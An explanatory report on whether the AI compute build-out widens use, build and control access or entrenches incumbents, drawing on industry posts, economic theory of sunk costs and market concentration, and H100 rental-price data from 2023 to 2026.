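# Does Expanding the Supply of AI Compute Widen Access or Deepen Incumbents' Advantage?

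## Compute, the build-out and three kinds of access

In the AI industry, "compute" means processing capacity, or how much arithmetic a stock of specialised chips can do for the people who train and run AI models. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, companies and governments have invested very large sums in these chips, the data centres that house them and the power that runs them. This investment is known as the build-out. Its backers often say that more compute will make AI accessible to everyone, while critics reply that most of the new capacity goes to firms that were already ahead. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly because "access" can mean several different things.

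### Training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. A language model takes in text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and calculates which token is likely to come next. This takes an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions, many of which can run at the same time. AI chips specialise in this kind of parallel arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), a type of chip first developed to draw images for video games. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium.

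To train a model, a developer runs text through it, measures its prediction errors, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them, and repeats this for weeks across thousands of chips. The chips exchange results constantly, so they need a very fast shared network. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. One chip or a small group can serve many customers at once, and a provider can spread the work over many sites. Developers pay for training before the model has earned anything, while the cost of inference rises with every request.

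The largest developers use compute for both inference and research and development. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between the two. Within research and development, at least in 2024, experiments took more compute than the final training runs did. Anyone who wants to build a leading model therefore has to pay for many experimental runs that customers never use.

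### From chip designer to customer

Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei all design AI chips. A cutting-edge design takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Most designers own no factories and send their designs to TSMC, a company based in Taiwan that makes nearly all the world's leading-edge AI chips. US export controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain. TSMC forms the circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The most expensive component is a special fast memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

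Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview updated in November 2026, identifies memory as perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025. Leaders of most of the big AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, so money alone does not determine who gets them.

Server makers then build the chips into racks, and data-centre owners install the racks and connect them to power and networks. The biggest owners are the hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that they hold over 70% of the world's AI compute. Newer firms such as CoreWeave, known as neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips. All the hyperscalers except Meta run large rental businesses too. Their tenants include frontier developers, the companies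 that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers sell the use of their models, either as finished products like ChatGPT or through an API, an interface that lets another company's software send text to a model for a per-token fee.

Some firms operate at several levels of the supply chain. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out computing capacity, and trains and sells its own Gemini models. OpenAI and Anthropic, despite their size, own very little of the hardware they use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that each level has few suppliers, that ties of ownership and investment between levels are growing, and that demand often exceeds supply. Customers at the end of the chain depend on suppliers at every level, including many they have no contract with.

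### Counting chips of different kinds

AI chips differ too much in computing power to be compared by number alone, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes a chip's maximum operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format now common in AI work, divides it by the same figure for the H100, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

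Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) matters because new chips are more powerful as well as more numerous. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the compute in those shipments doubled to 2 million H100e.

But the unit is based on a chip's peak speed on the specification sheet, which overstates how much useful work the chip does when it has to wait for data. Such waiting is common in inference, where a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new token, so memory speed limits how fast the chip can run. Chips also differ in memory capacity and software reliability. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

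Growth in H100e, the standard unit of compute, can greatly understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared H100e with an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Over one year, compute measured in H100e grew 2.6 times, while the capacity to run agents, measured on the index, grew 4.6 times.

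What chips can do also depends on how they are distributed, which a total in H100e does not capture. Ten thousand H100e on one fast network can train a substantial model. If they are split into small lots across hundreds of companies, they can still answer a great many requests, but they cannot train such a model, at least by ordinary methods.

### The size of the build-out

By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e, roughly three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take weeks or months to install, so not all of them were running. If the delay averages one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year, and if it averages two, about 12 million. These estimates are based on company accounts, analysts and press reports, and the ranges around the more detailed figures typically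 span a factor of two.

Totals for 2026 are less certain. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that the sites Epoch AI was tracking in July, some of them still under construction, came to about 12 million H100e, or about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million. A stock of 20 million growing at the 2025 rate would have reached 35 million or a little more by then, so the 44 million figure may be somewhat high, perhaps because it mixes finished and unfinished sites. A fair working estimate for mid-2026 is 35 to 45 million H100e.

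Growth in newly added capacity has slowed but remains very fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at about six times a year in 2023 and about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means that newly added capacity now doubles every nine months.

Spending has grown more slowly than compute because each generation of chips does more arithmetic per dollar. Hyperscalers' capital spending has risen about 70% a year, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year. Together, these rates imply that new compute would slightly more than double each year. In 2025 it actually increased 2.7 times.

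Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Economists at Goldman Sachs reached about the same total when they checked it against company profits and official investment and trade statistics, with just under $600 billion of it in the United States. Vanguard's chart *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the hyperscalers alone spending $777 billion in 2026, up from $416 billion in 2025. In the forecasts Vanguard collected, their spending passes $1 trillion in 2027 and then stays nearly flat until 2030.

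It is uncertain whether the hyperscalers can keep spending at this pace. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their cash spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, which would leave them dependent on reserves or outside finance. Even if their budgets stayed flat, though, they would still add chips every year, and the new chips would be better.

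The build-out has not made compute plentiful. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### Use, build and control

Access to use means being able to call a model or product that someone else runs, at an affordable price. Access to build means being able to train, adapt or run a model oneself. Control means being able to decide what a model does and on what terms, without another firm being able to withdraw it. The differences are easiest to see for a small company. Suppose a company of ten people writes software that medical clinics use to summarise the letters hospitals send about patients.

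They start by buying tokens. Their software sends each letter through an API to a frontier developer's model, which returns a summary in seconds for a small fee. The company needs no chips or machine-learning staff to use a model it could never afford to build. This is access to use. The company cannot inspect the model's internals or insist that next month's version behave like this month's. The developer can raise the price, retire the version that the product relies on, tighten its rules on medical text, or launch a summarising product of its own. If the company buys through a cloud provider that hosts the model, the provider can also close the account. When capacity runs short, the developer or the cloud provider decides whose requests wait.

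Suppose the company then rents a few chips and runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody with enough hardware can download. It pays by the hour whether or not any letters arrive, and it needs an engineer to keep the system running. In exchange, it can train the model further on its own examples, keep one version for as long as it likes, and stop sending patients' letters to a model developer. This is already a modest form of access to build. Epoch AI lists control and data privacy among the reasons some businesses buy chips outright.

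The company also has a good deal of control at this point, because no one can take back its copy of the model. The licence may still limit what it can do with the model, and the original developer may stop releasing new versions, which would leave the company with an ageing one. The provider it rents chips from can also refuse to renew the contract. If a dozen other providers have chips free at a similar price, the company can move its copy and keep running it, but if every provider is full, its current one has nearly as much power over it as the API seller had.

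Finally, the company could train its own model. It may be able to afford a small one that only summarises medical letters. It would then choose the training data, decide how the model behaves, and own the parameters without depending on anyone else's licence. A frontier model needs far more compute. Nvidia's H100 sold for about $34,000 when it came out, so a thousand of them would have cost about $34 million, not counting servers, networking or a building. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five leading developers and was using the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s.

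Training a model can also make a company more dependent on its suppliers. A company can fairly easily replace a handful of chips used for inference, but a large networked cluster that is available for weeks at a time is harder to replace, and fewer firms can offer one. OpenAI and Anthropic can build models as well as anyone, yet they still do most of that work on other companies' machines. A small company that bought its own cluster would no longer have to rent from a cloud provider, but it would still need electricity and a chip maker willing to sell to it again when the hardware aged.

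More chips could have different effects on access to use AI, access to build it and control over it. Tokens might become so cheap that every clinic in a country could afford AI summaries, while a company that wanted to train a model found no cluster free because larger customers had booked them all in advance. Or rented chips might become plentiful enough for small firms to run their own models without depending heavily on any one provider. People who promise wider access through more compute seldom specify which kind they mean, and evidence for one kind is not evidence for the others. The narrower question is which of the three widens when the supply of compute grows.

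## The argument for wider access and the argument against it

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in a blog post titled *Abundant Intelligence* that building more compute will bring AI to more people. He expects almost everyone to want more AI working on their behalf, and suggested that people may come to regard access to it as a fundamental human right. With 10 gigawatts of compute (the industry measures large data centres by the power they draw), he wrote, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and he did not want a shortage to force a choice between them. He proposed a "factory" that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, which he thought would take years to achieve.

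In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI described the expansion as a flywheel that would pay for itself, in which more compute allows better models, better models attract more use, and the revenue from that use buys more compute. It also reported that it had already secured the 10 gigawatts of American capacity it had planned for 2029, having added over 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. It did not say how much of the 10 gigawatts was already running.

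In *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026), OpenAI executive Sarah Friar argued that cheaper models make more tasks worth doing and give individuals and small businesses abilities that only much larger organisations used to have. The day before, OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. But Friar also wrote that making models cheaper takes more than additional data centres. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, had helped improve the software that runs OpenAI's models, which cut the cost of serving them by 20%. Friar did not say how much of the price cuts came from new capacity, so they are weak evidence that building data centres lowers prices.

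### Four premises

OpenAI's posts do not present the argument in steps, but it takes four premises to get from more data centres to AI within everyone's reach:

1. More supply lowers the price of compute.
2. Newcomers can get compute at the lower price.
3. Companies that sell AI services pass the savings on to their customers.
4. Cheaper AI lets more people build with it and control it.

Different kinds of access depend on different premises. A clinic that only wants cheap summaries needs the price of compute to fall and token sellers to pass on the savings. It matters little to the clinic whether new firms can rent chips, except that new sellers might push prices down further. A company that wants to build or control a model has to get the chips itself, so it depends on the second premise.

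Nearly all of OpenAI's evidence is about use. Friar counted more than a billion active users and more than two million businesses, and both figures can keep growing without anyone outside OpenAI gaining a say over what its models do. On influence, OpenAI's view is close to that of its critics. It wrote in its post on compute infrastructure that the countries and companies able to build compute at scale will help shape AI's future.

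### A study of the market for compute

*Compute for Gen AI* (2025), by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, gives the most detailed defence of the first two premises. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, commissioned the study. Under the consultancy's usual terms, the client chooses the question and the consultancy reaches its own findings. AWS had a large stake in the answer, because the European Commission and Britain's competition authority had both warned that a few large firms might restrict rivals' access to compute. The study concluded that regulation might be premature.

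The consultancy's evidence is still useful. It counted more than 100 providers of compute for generative AI, among them neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda, and 48 server makers that put Nvidia's chips in machines for customers' own premises. It reported that the inflation-adjusted price of GPU processing power had fallen by about 74% since 2019. Buyers also seemed to shop around. In a Google Cloud survey, 93% of organisations used more than one source of compute for generative AI, and OpenAI had contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google.

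The number of providers is weaker evidence of wide access than it seems. Copenhagen Economics acknowledged that it could not determine whether all these firms' services are substitutes, and that conditions may differ for training a model from scratch. A hundred places to rent a few chips would help a company that summarises hospital letters, but not one that needs a large cluster. The server makers offer an alternative to the cloud but not to Nvidia. One source the study cites suggests that the three largest clouds, AWS, Microsoft and Google, may account for nearly 96% of new AI projects in the public cloud.

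Copenhagen Economics took the price figure, a fall of 74% over about six years, from a post on the blogging site Medium. Better chips alone would produce a fall of roughly that size. If performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, the price of a given amount of arithmetic falls by nearly 80% in six years. Rental prices for a given chip are a more direct test of the effect of supply. The consultancy also cites surveys in which many developers and users of generative AI did not name the cost of compute as their main obstacle. If they are right, cheaper compute would leave the main obstacle in place for many of them.

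### Why critics expect concentration

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra describe a developer that pays a very large sum to train a general model, a smaller one to adapt it to each field, and little to answer each request. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. That is $1.30 each if spread over 100 million customers, and $130 each over one million. A developer with more customers can therefore charge less and still recover its costs. It can also spread the cost across industries, because the same model can correct prose, check code and plan holidays.

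Spending on compute for the leading models had been roughly tripling each year. As that spending rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra accept that the market is growing too, and they leave open whether it or the spending will grow faster.

Yet the same paper describes fierce competition. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. A year later 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and users comparing answers from the best two models preferred the leader's only about 52% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer.

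Low prices of this sort please customers but leave nothing to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra compare the situation with the early years of search engines and social networks, when many firms entered, lost money for years in the hope of winning the whole market, and eventually gave way to one or a few survivors that could raise their margins. They already saw smaller developers giving up their independence. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI in March 2024, alongside a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. So we would expect to see cheap AI early on both in a market that ends up concentrated and in one that stays competitive. The paper recognises that the comparison with social networks has limits, because a person using ChatGPT gains little directly when others join. Korinek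 and Vipra also say there would be little cause for concern if competition stayed as intense as it was in 2024.

Their other worry is vertical integration, where one firm operates at several stages of the supply chain or ties itself closely to firms at other stages. A cloud owner with its own models could withhold compute from rival developers or charge them more. Integration can also lower prices, because two separate firms would each add a margin, while a combined firm adds only one. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, describe a market settling into three coalitions that join cloud and models: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google on its own.

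At least one of these ties has loosened. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use that position to strangle the younger company. By August 2026, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) listed Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave and Oracle among OpenAI's suppliers, alongside Microsoft and Nvidia, and announced test results for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first in-house inference chip. Friar wrote that a choice of suppliers helps the company keep prices in check. A developer of OpenAI's size can play suppliers off against each other, while a startup that needs one cluster for three months has much less bargaining power. Friar calls the result a "compounding advantage", in which efficiency lowers prices for users and growth pays for the next round of investment. Her critics could accept nearly all of that description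 and still object to its consequences.

New hardware can favour incumbents even while it makes tokens cheaper. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis of the cost of running models, compares costs per petabyte of data a chip reads from its memory, a common bottleneck in inference. A firm that has already paid for its H100s can keep them running for about $0.054 per petabyte. A newcomer buying Nvidia's GB300 class of hardware in 2026 has a full cost of about $0.174, or 3.2 times as much. At any price between the two, the owner of the old chips makes money on each request while the newcomer loses money. If memory chips stay scarce, the gap lasts longer, because owners keep their old machines in service and the tokens from them hold prices down. The comparison somewhat overstates the incumbents' advantage, because they also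 had to pay for their chips once, and a newcomer can avoid part of the disadvantage by renting old chips.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, sees power as the main issue. Its *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that the industry's belief in ever larger models benefits the firms that already own the data, the machines and the routes to customers, and that the largest of them gain from the data-centre boom even if AI disappoints. *Data Centers and the AI Monopoly Race* (2026), by ILSR, an American group that campaigns against corporate concentration, makes the same charge about the deals behind the boom, which involve private equity firms and utilities as well as developers.

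AI Now's evidence is mixed. It observed that the group of leading firms (Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) had hardly changed in two years. Three of the six are young companies, which counts against the view that the market is closed to newcomers. But OpenAI had Microsoft's backing and Anthropic had Amazon's and Google's, so neither reached the front simply by renting compute on the open market.

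The group's point about control is harder to answer. It argues that institutions mostly use AI on people, in hiring, banking, policing and immigration, and that those people can rarely contest the outcome. A lower token price helps the employer who screens applications at least as much as it helps the applicant. Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute wrote about control at the level of countries in June 2026, arguing that Europe's AI market depends so heavily on the dominant American firms that raising supply and demand will not end that dependence.

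### Spending that grows with the market

The market for AI is growing fast, but growth need not make room for more firms, as the economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs are exogenous, meaning that technology fixes them, like the price of the smallest workable factory. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend, usually on advertising or research, because the spending makes customers prefer their product.

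In one standard textbook model of competition, N identical firms share total sales of S, and each earns S/N² before paying its sunk cost F. New firms enter until those earnings only just cover F, so N equals the square root of S/F. If F is fixed, a market four times as large has twice as many firms. For example, a market worth 16 times F holds four firms, and one worth 64 times F holds eight.

If firms compete on quality, each has reason to spend more as the market grows, because a better product wins a share of a larger total, and its rivals have to keep up. If F stays at one sixteenth of S, the number of firms remains at four however large the market becomes. The extra revenue that would have supported new firms is spent on quality instead.

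In a standard version of this model, the number of firms in a large market depends on how steeply the cost of quality rises with each further improvement, not on the price of quality itself. If the cost rises slowly, one firm can pull well ahead by outspending the rest, and fewer firms survive. If the compute behind a given quality becomes half as expensive, firms spend the same money as before and end up with better products. This is a serious objection to the idea that cheap compute lowers the cost of entering the AI industry, because that cost depends on what rivals choose to spend, and they may spend the whole saving on larger training runs.

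Evidence for the theory comes mainly from older industries. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* (Román, 2010) compared retail trades in Chile. Where heavy spending on advertising was unlikely, larger markets were less concentrated. Among supermarkets, where advertising matters more, concentration did not vary with market size. In *Technology and Market Structure*, Sutton extended the theory to research and development, where much depends on how far a firm can profit from its research. *Technological concentrations*, a review in Times Higher Education, praised the book but found the evidence messier than its theories.

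AI fits the theory only in part. Training is a sunk cost, and spending more on it improves quality fairly predictably, because performance improves with compute along regular curves known as scaling laws. But the theory also requires that better quality add little to the cost of each unit sold. Larger models, and models that reason at length, cost more per request, so customers with simple needs have good reason to choose something cheaper, which leaves room for other sellers.

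How many sellers survive also depends on how much customers care about small differences between models. He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, built an economic model in which a small lead in capability is enough to win the whole market. The leader sets its price just low enough that buyers would choose its model even over a slightly weaker one sold at cost, which gives buyers a good price but leaves the weaker firm with no customers. *Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, instead describes an actual market in which models are fairly interchangeable and switching is easy. It predicts that developers will therefore try to tie customers in through the products and services they build on top of the models.

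The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. This growth alone is consistent with Sutton's theory, which concerns the share held by the largest firms and allows for any number of small ones. The OECD also tracks which developers offer the best model available at some price. That group grew from two to eight in three years, and its members seldom stay in it for more than a few months, which is harder to reconcile with a market that is closing. However, a developer can qualify with a cheap model far less capable than the most capable ones, and the OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic.

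Such rivalry can also produce more data centres than customers need. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, models the build-out as a race for a few dominant positions. Each firm ignores the harm its spending does to the others' chances, and total investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times where demand responds less to price. The model assumes that a few winners take most of the market, so it isn't evidence that they will, but it does explain why firms might keep building past the point where the compute pays for itself. The paper predicts that larger booms will end in deeper busts, with forced sales of specialised equipment. Those sales might be the cheapest way for a newcomer with cash to get compute.

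### The access effect and the performance effect

Sutton's theory is about the number of firms. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, looked instead at what each developer can do with its money as compute becomes cheaper and algorithms improve. In their account, money buys operations at a rate that depends on hardware prices, and those operations produce performance at a rate that depends on the training algorithm. An improvement in either rate gives more performance for the same investment. If plentiful supply lowered compute rents, the effect would be the same as that of better hardware, since both give more operations per dollar.

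Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys better performance over time. If everyone gets the same improvements, abilities spread to smaller developers while the largest investors keep reaching new ones first.

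An invented example helps compare the two effects. An incumbent has $10 billion to spend on compute and an entrant has $100 million. The price of an hour on one AI chip falls from $2 to $1.

| | At $2 an hour | At $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hours the incumbent can buy | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| Hours the entrant can buy | 50 million | 100 million |
| Ratio between them | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
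| Cost of a task that needs 80 million hours | $160 million | $80 million |
| Cost of a tenth of the incumbent's hours | $1 billion | $1 billion |

When the price halves, the entrant can afford the 80-million-hour task, which it could not before, and has $20 million left over. This access effect is a large gain for anyone who wants to do that particular task. But if the entrant's goal is to have at least a tenth of the incumbent's compute, the lower price does not help. A tenth of the incumbent's hours costs $1 billion at either price, because the incumbent buys twice as many hours when the price halves. The same is true of any fall in price, as long as both firms pay the same price and spend their whole budgets.

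The gap in quality between two models can shrink even when the ratio of their compute hours stays the same. Suppose that each doubling of compute removes 10% of a model's avoidable errors. A hundredfold difference in compute is between six and seven doublings, so the entrant's model makes about twice as many avoidable errors as the incumbent's. If the price falls enough for both firms to double their compute, both models make 10% fewer. The entrant's model still makes about twice as many, but the difference in the number of errors has also shrunk by 10%. If customers care about that number, the entrant has gained a little ground. Pilz and colleagues caution that measured performance improves smoothly while useful abilities may appear abruptly, so a small gap in errors could still separate a model that can do a job from one that cannot.

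Changing the assumptions often shifts the outcome in the incumbent's favour. If the incumbent's investors respond to cheaper compute by doubling its budget to $20 billion, the ratio widens to 200 to 1. Pilz and colleagues consider this response typical, since the largest investors have raised their spending much faster than others. The ratio also widens to 200 to 1 if the entrant is locked into an old contract at $2 an hour, which would also leave it unable to afford the 80-million-hour task. Unpublished algorithms that get more from each hour add to the incumbent's lead, but a comparison of hours does not capture them.

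Other changes help the entrant. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, and further spending on that problem brings almost no improvement. A smaller firm that reaches the ceiling has caught up if customers need nothing better. A leader may also release its model's parameters, and then the entrant does not have to pay for the training.

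Wider access also has risks. Pilz and colleagues wrote mainly about dangerous abilities, such as helping to design biological weapons. They expect these abilities to appear first in the largest investors' models and later in many others as costs fall, and they want the largest investors to use the time in between to warn governments and prepare defences. Korinek and Vipra see a similar conflict in releasing models openly, which is good for competition but could become unsafe as the models grow more capable.

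Whether an entrant should care about the 80 million hours or the ratio depends on its customers. The company that summarises hospital letters only needs a model that does the job accurately, and its clinics lose nothing if a better one exists elsewhere. Trading is different, because a firm makes money partly by being faster or better informed than the firm on the other side. Pilz and colleagues also mention law, where opposing sides use their models against each other. A small law firm's new model could draft better arguments than any it could afford a year earlier, and the firm could still lose more cases because its opponents' models have improved too.

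## Whether more supply lowers the price of renting compute

The example of the incumbent and the entrant assumed that the price of a chip-hour would fall. The rent on an Nvidia H100 fell by a little over 40% between 2023 and October 2025, but then rose by more than a third in five months, although chip makers were shipping more compute than ever. Ordinary cloud computing, the rental of general-purpose servers, had a building boom a decade earlier, and economists have measured how its prices changed.

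### Prices in ordinary cloud computing

*The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2018) tracks, quarter by quarter, the prices that Amazon, Microsoft and Google posted online for computing, databases and storage. It also records the products' characteristics, so the prices of similar products can be compared as the machines improve. Amazon's price for computing fell by about 7% a year on average between 2009, when the Amazon data begin, and 2016.

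Prices fell faster towards the end of the period. NBER's *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud* (2018), a summary of the same research, reports double-digit annual declines for basic cloud services between 2014 and 2016. Revenue from web services grew by 70% in 2015 and 55% in 2016. If prices fall by 10% while revenue rises by 70%, the quantity sold has risen by nearly 90%. So heavy investment, fast-growing demand and falling prices have occurred together at least once before.

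The price cuts did not continue at that pace. Fortune (2016) reported that Jonathan Atkin, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, saw no significant price changes at the three big clouds in the last quarter of 2015, though Amazon trimmed some prices in January. According to S&P Global's *In Q3'21, hyperscale cloud providers changed 300,000 pricing line items* (2022), benchmark prices hardly moved in the third quarter of 2021. The benchmark may have missed some gains, since many of those 300,000 changes were new products, and customers benefit from getting a better machine at the old price. These are only two quarters, but they fit a market that a few firms dominate. BLS, the US agency that measures producer prices, describes the industry as highly concentrated and says the largest providers have the most influence over prices.

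Lower list prices did not make it easy for customers to leave, largely because of committed-spend discounts and egress fees. Under a committed-spend discount, a customer promises to spend a minimum amount with one provider, usually over one to three years, in return for prices below list. Suppose a company has promised cloud A $1 million a year for three years in exchange for 30% off. If cloud B lists the same machines at 20% below A's list price a year later, the company still pays less at A. If B lists them at 40% below, its machines are cheaper, but the company owes A the remaining $2 million whether or not it uses A's machines. Anything it spends at B is an added expense until the commitment ends, which is when B has its best chance of winning the company's business.

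An egress fee is a charge for moving data out of a provider's cloud, while moving data in is usually free. At 8 cents a gigabyte, roughly what the big clouds have listed for modest volumes, a company with 500 terabytes in storage would pay $40,000 to move it to another provider. It would also have to rewrite any software that relied on the old provider's databases. Egress fees also affect a company that stays but wants to run some of its work on cheaper machines elsewhere, because it pays each time it moves data out. Regulators have begun to restrict these fees.

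The fee matters more for AI work that moves more data. The parameters of a large open-weight model take up about a terabyte, so moving them costs about $80 at that rate, while moving a petabyte of training video costs $80,000. A firm with that much training data has good reason to rent chips where the data are already stored, even at a higher hourly price. Byrne and colleagues used posted prices, so their series leaves out the discounts that large customers got and the cost of leaving a provider.

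### The rent on an H100, 2023 to 2026

Copenhagen Economics reported that rental prices for GPUs often used in generative AI fell from peaks of $8 an hour in 2023 to less than $2 in 2024. That probably overstates the drop for most buyers, because the two prices seem to come from different kinds of rental. Customers who signed one-year contracts in 2023 paid far less than $8 an hour.

The most useful series comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry and also arranges some rentals. For the one-year index it launched in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the firm asks more than 100 providers and buyers each month what they charge or pay, keeps the middle half of the answers, and checks them against transactions. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* presents that survey alongside an on-demand price, which customers pay by the hour without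 commitment, and a composite of many sources. All figures in the table are in dollars per H100 per hour.

| Period | One-year contract | On demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | no figure | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
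| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | sold out | 2.80 |

The midpoint of one-year rental prices for an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. At $1.70, a chip rented every hour of the year brings in just under $15,000, so a provider that paid $34,000 for it would need more than two years to earn back the price of the chip alone. By March 2026 the one-year price had risen 38% to $2.35, and some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier.

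When Nvidia began shipping its next generation of chips, called Blackwell, which do the same work at much lower cost, SemiAnalysis recalls a general assumption that they would lower H100 rents. Instead, rents for both rose. In April 2026, the venture investor Tunguz noted that the hourly price of a B200, a Blackwell chip, had risen from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks on an index run by the firm Ornn.

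Rents appear to have stayed high for most of the year. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts an index of actual neocloud transactions at $2.74 in mid-October. This index differs from the one-year survey and may cover other contract lengths, so the two figures support a further rise after the spring but are a poor guide to its size. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) described rents at the end of November as up over the year, and EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that they were still rising that month.

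Yet The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from the same weeks, described a sudden oversupply. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to offload servers they had committed to. The conflicting accounts could both be right, since an oversupply would appear in brokers' deals before it appeared in an index built from contracts or posted rates.

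### Why the indices disagree

The composite index in the table fell by more than half between late 2023 and October 2025, then barely moved while one-year contract prices rose by 38%. The index's method may explain part of this. Every hour SemiAnalysis takes one price from each hyperscaler, neocloud and online marketplace on its list, averages them with extra weight on the hyperscalers, and blends in its contract survey. It picks sources whose prices tend to move with the market and tries to avoid static price lists, but the extra weight on hyperscalers could still hide a sharper rise elsewhere. SemiAnalysis also argues that posted prices, which some other indices rely on, often change only after contract prices have moved. A provider typically leaves its on-demand price unchanged for a long time, so when demand rises, the share of its chips that are rented changes first. On-demand H100s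 were sold out from February to April 2026, so customers couldn't rent them at the posted prices.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in promoting its contract survey over rival indices, but the sold-out months support its case. Advertised prices can also be wrong in the other direction. In mid-October 2026 the median of 36 advertised H100 rates was $3.53, 79 cents above the transaction index for the same chip.

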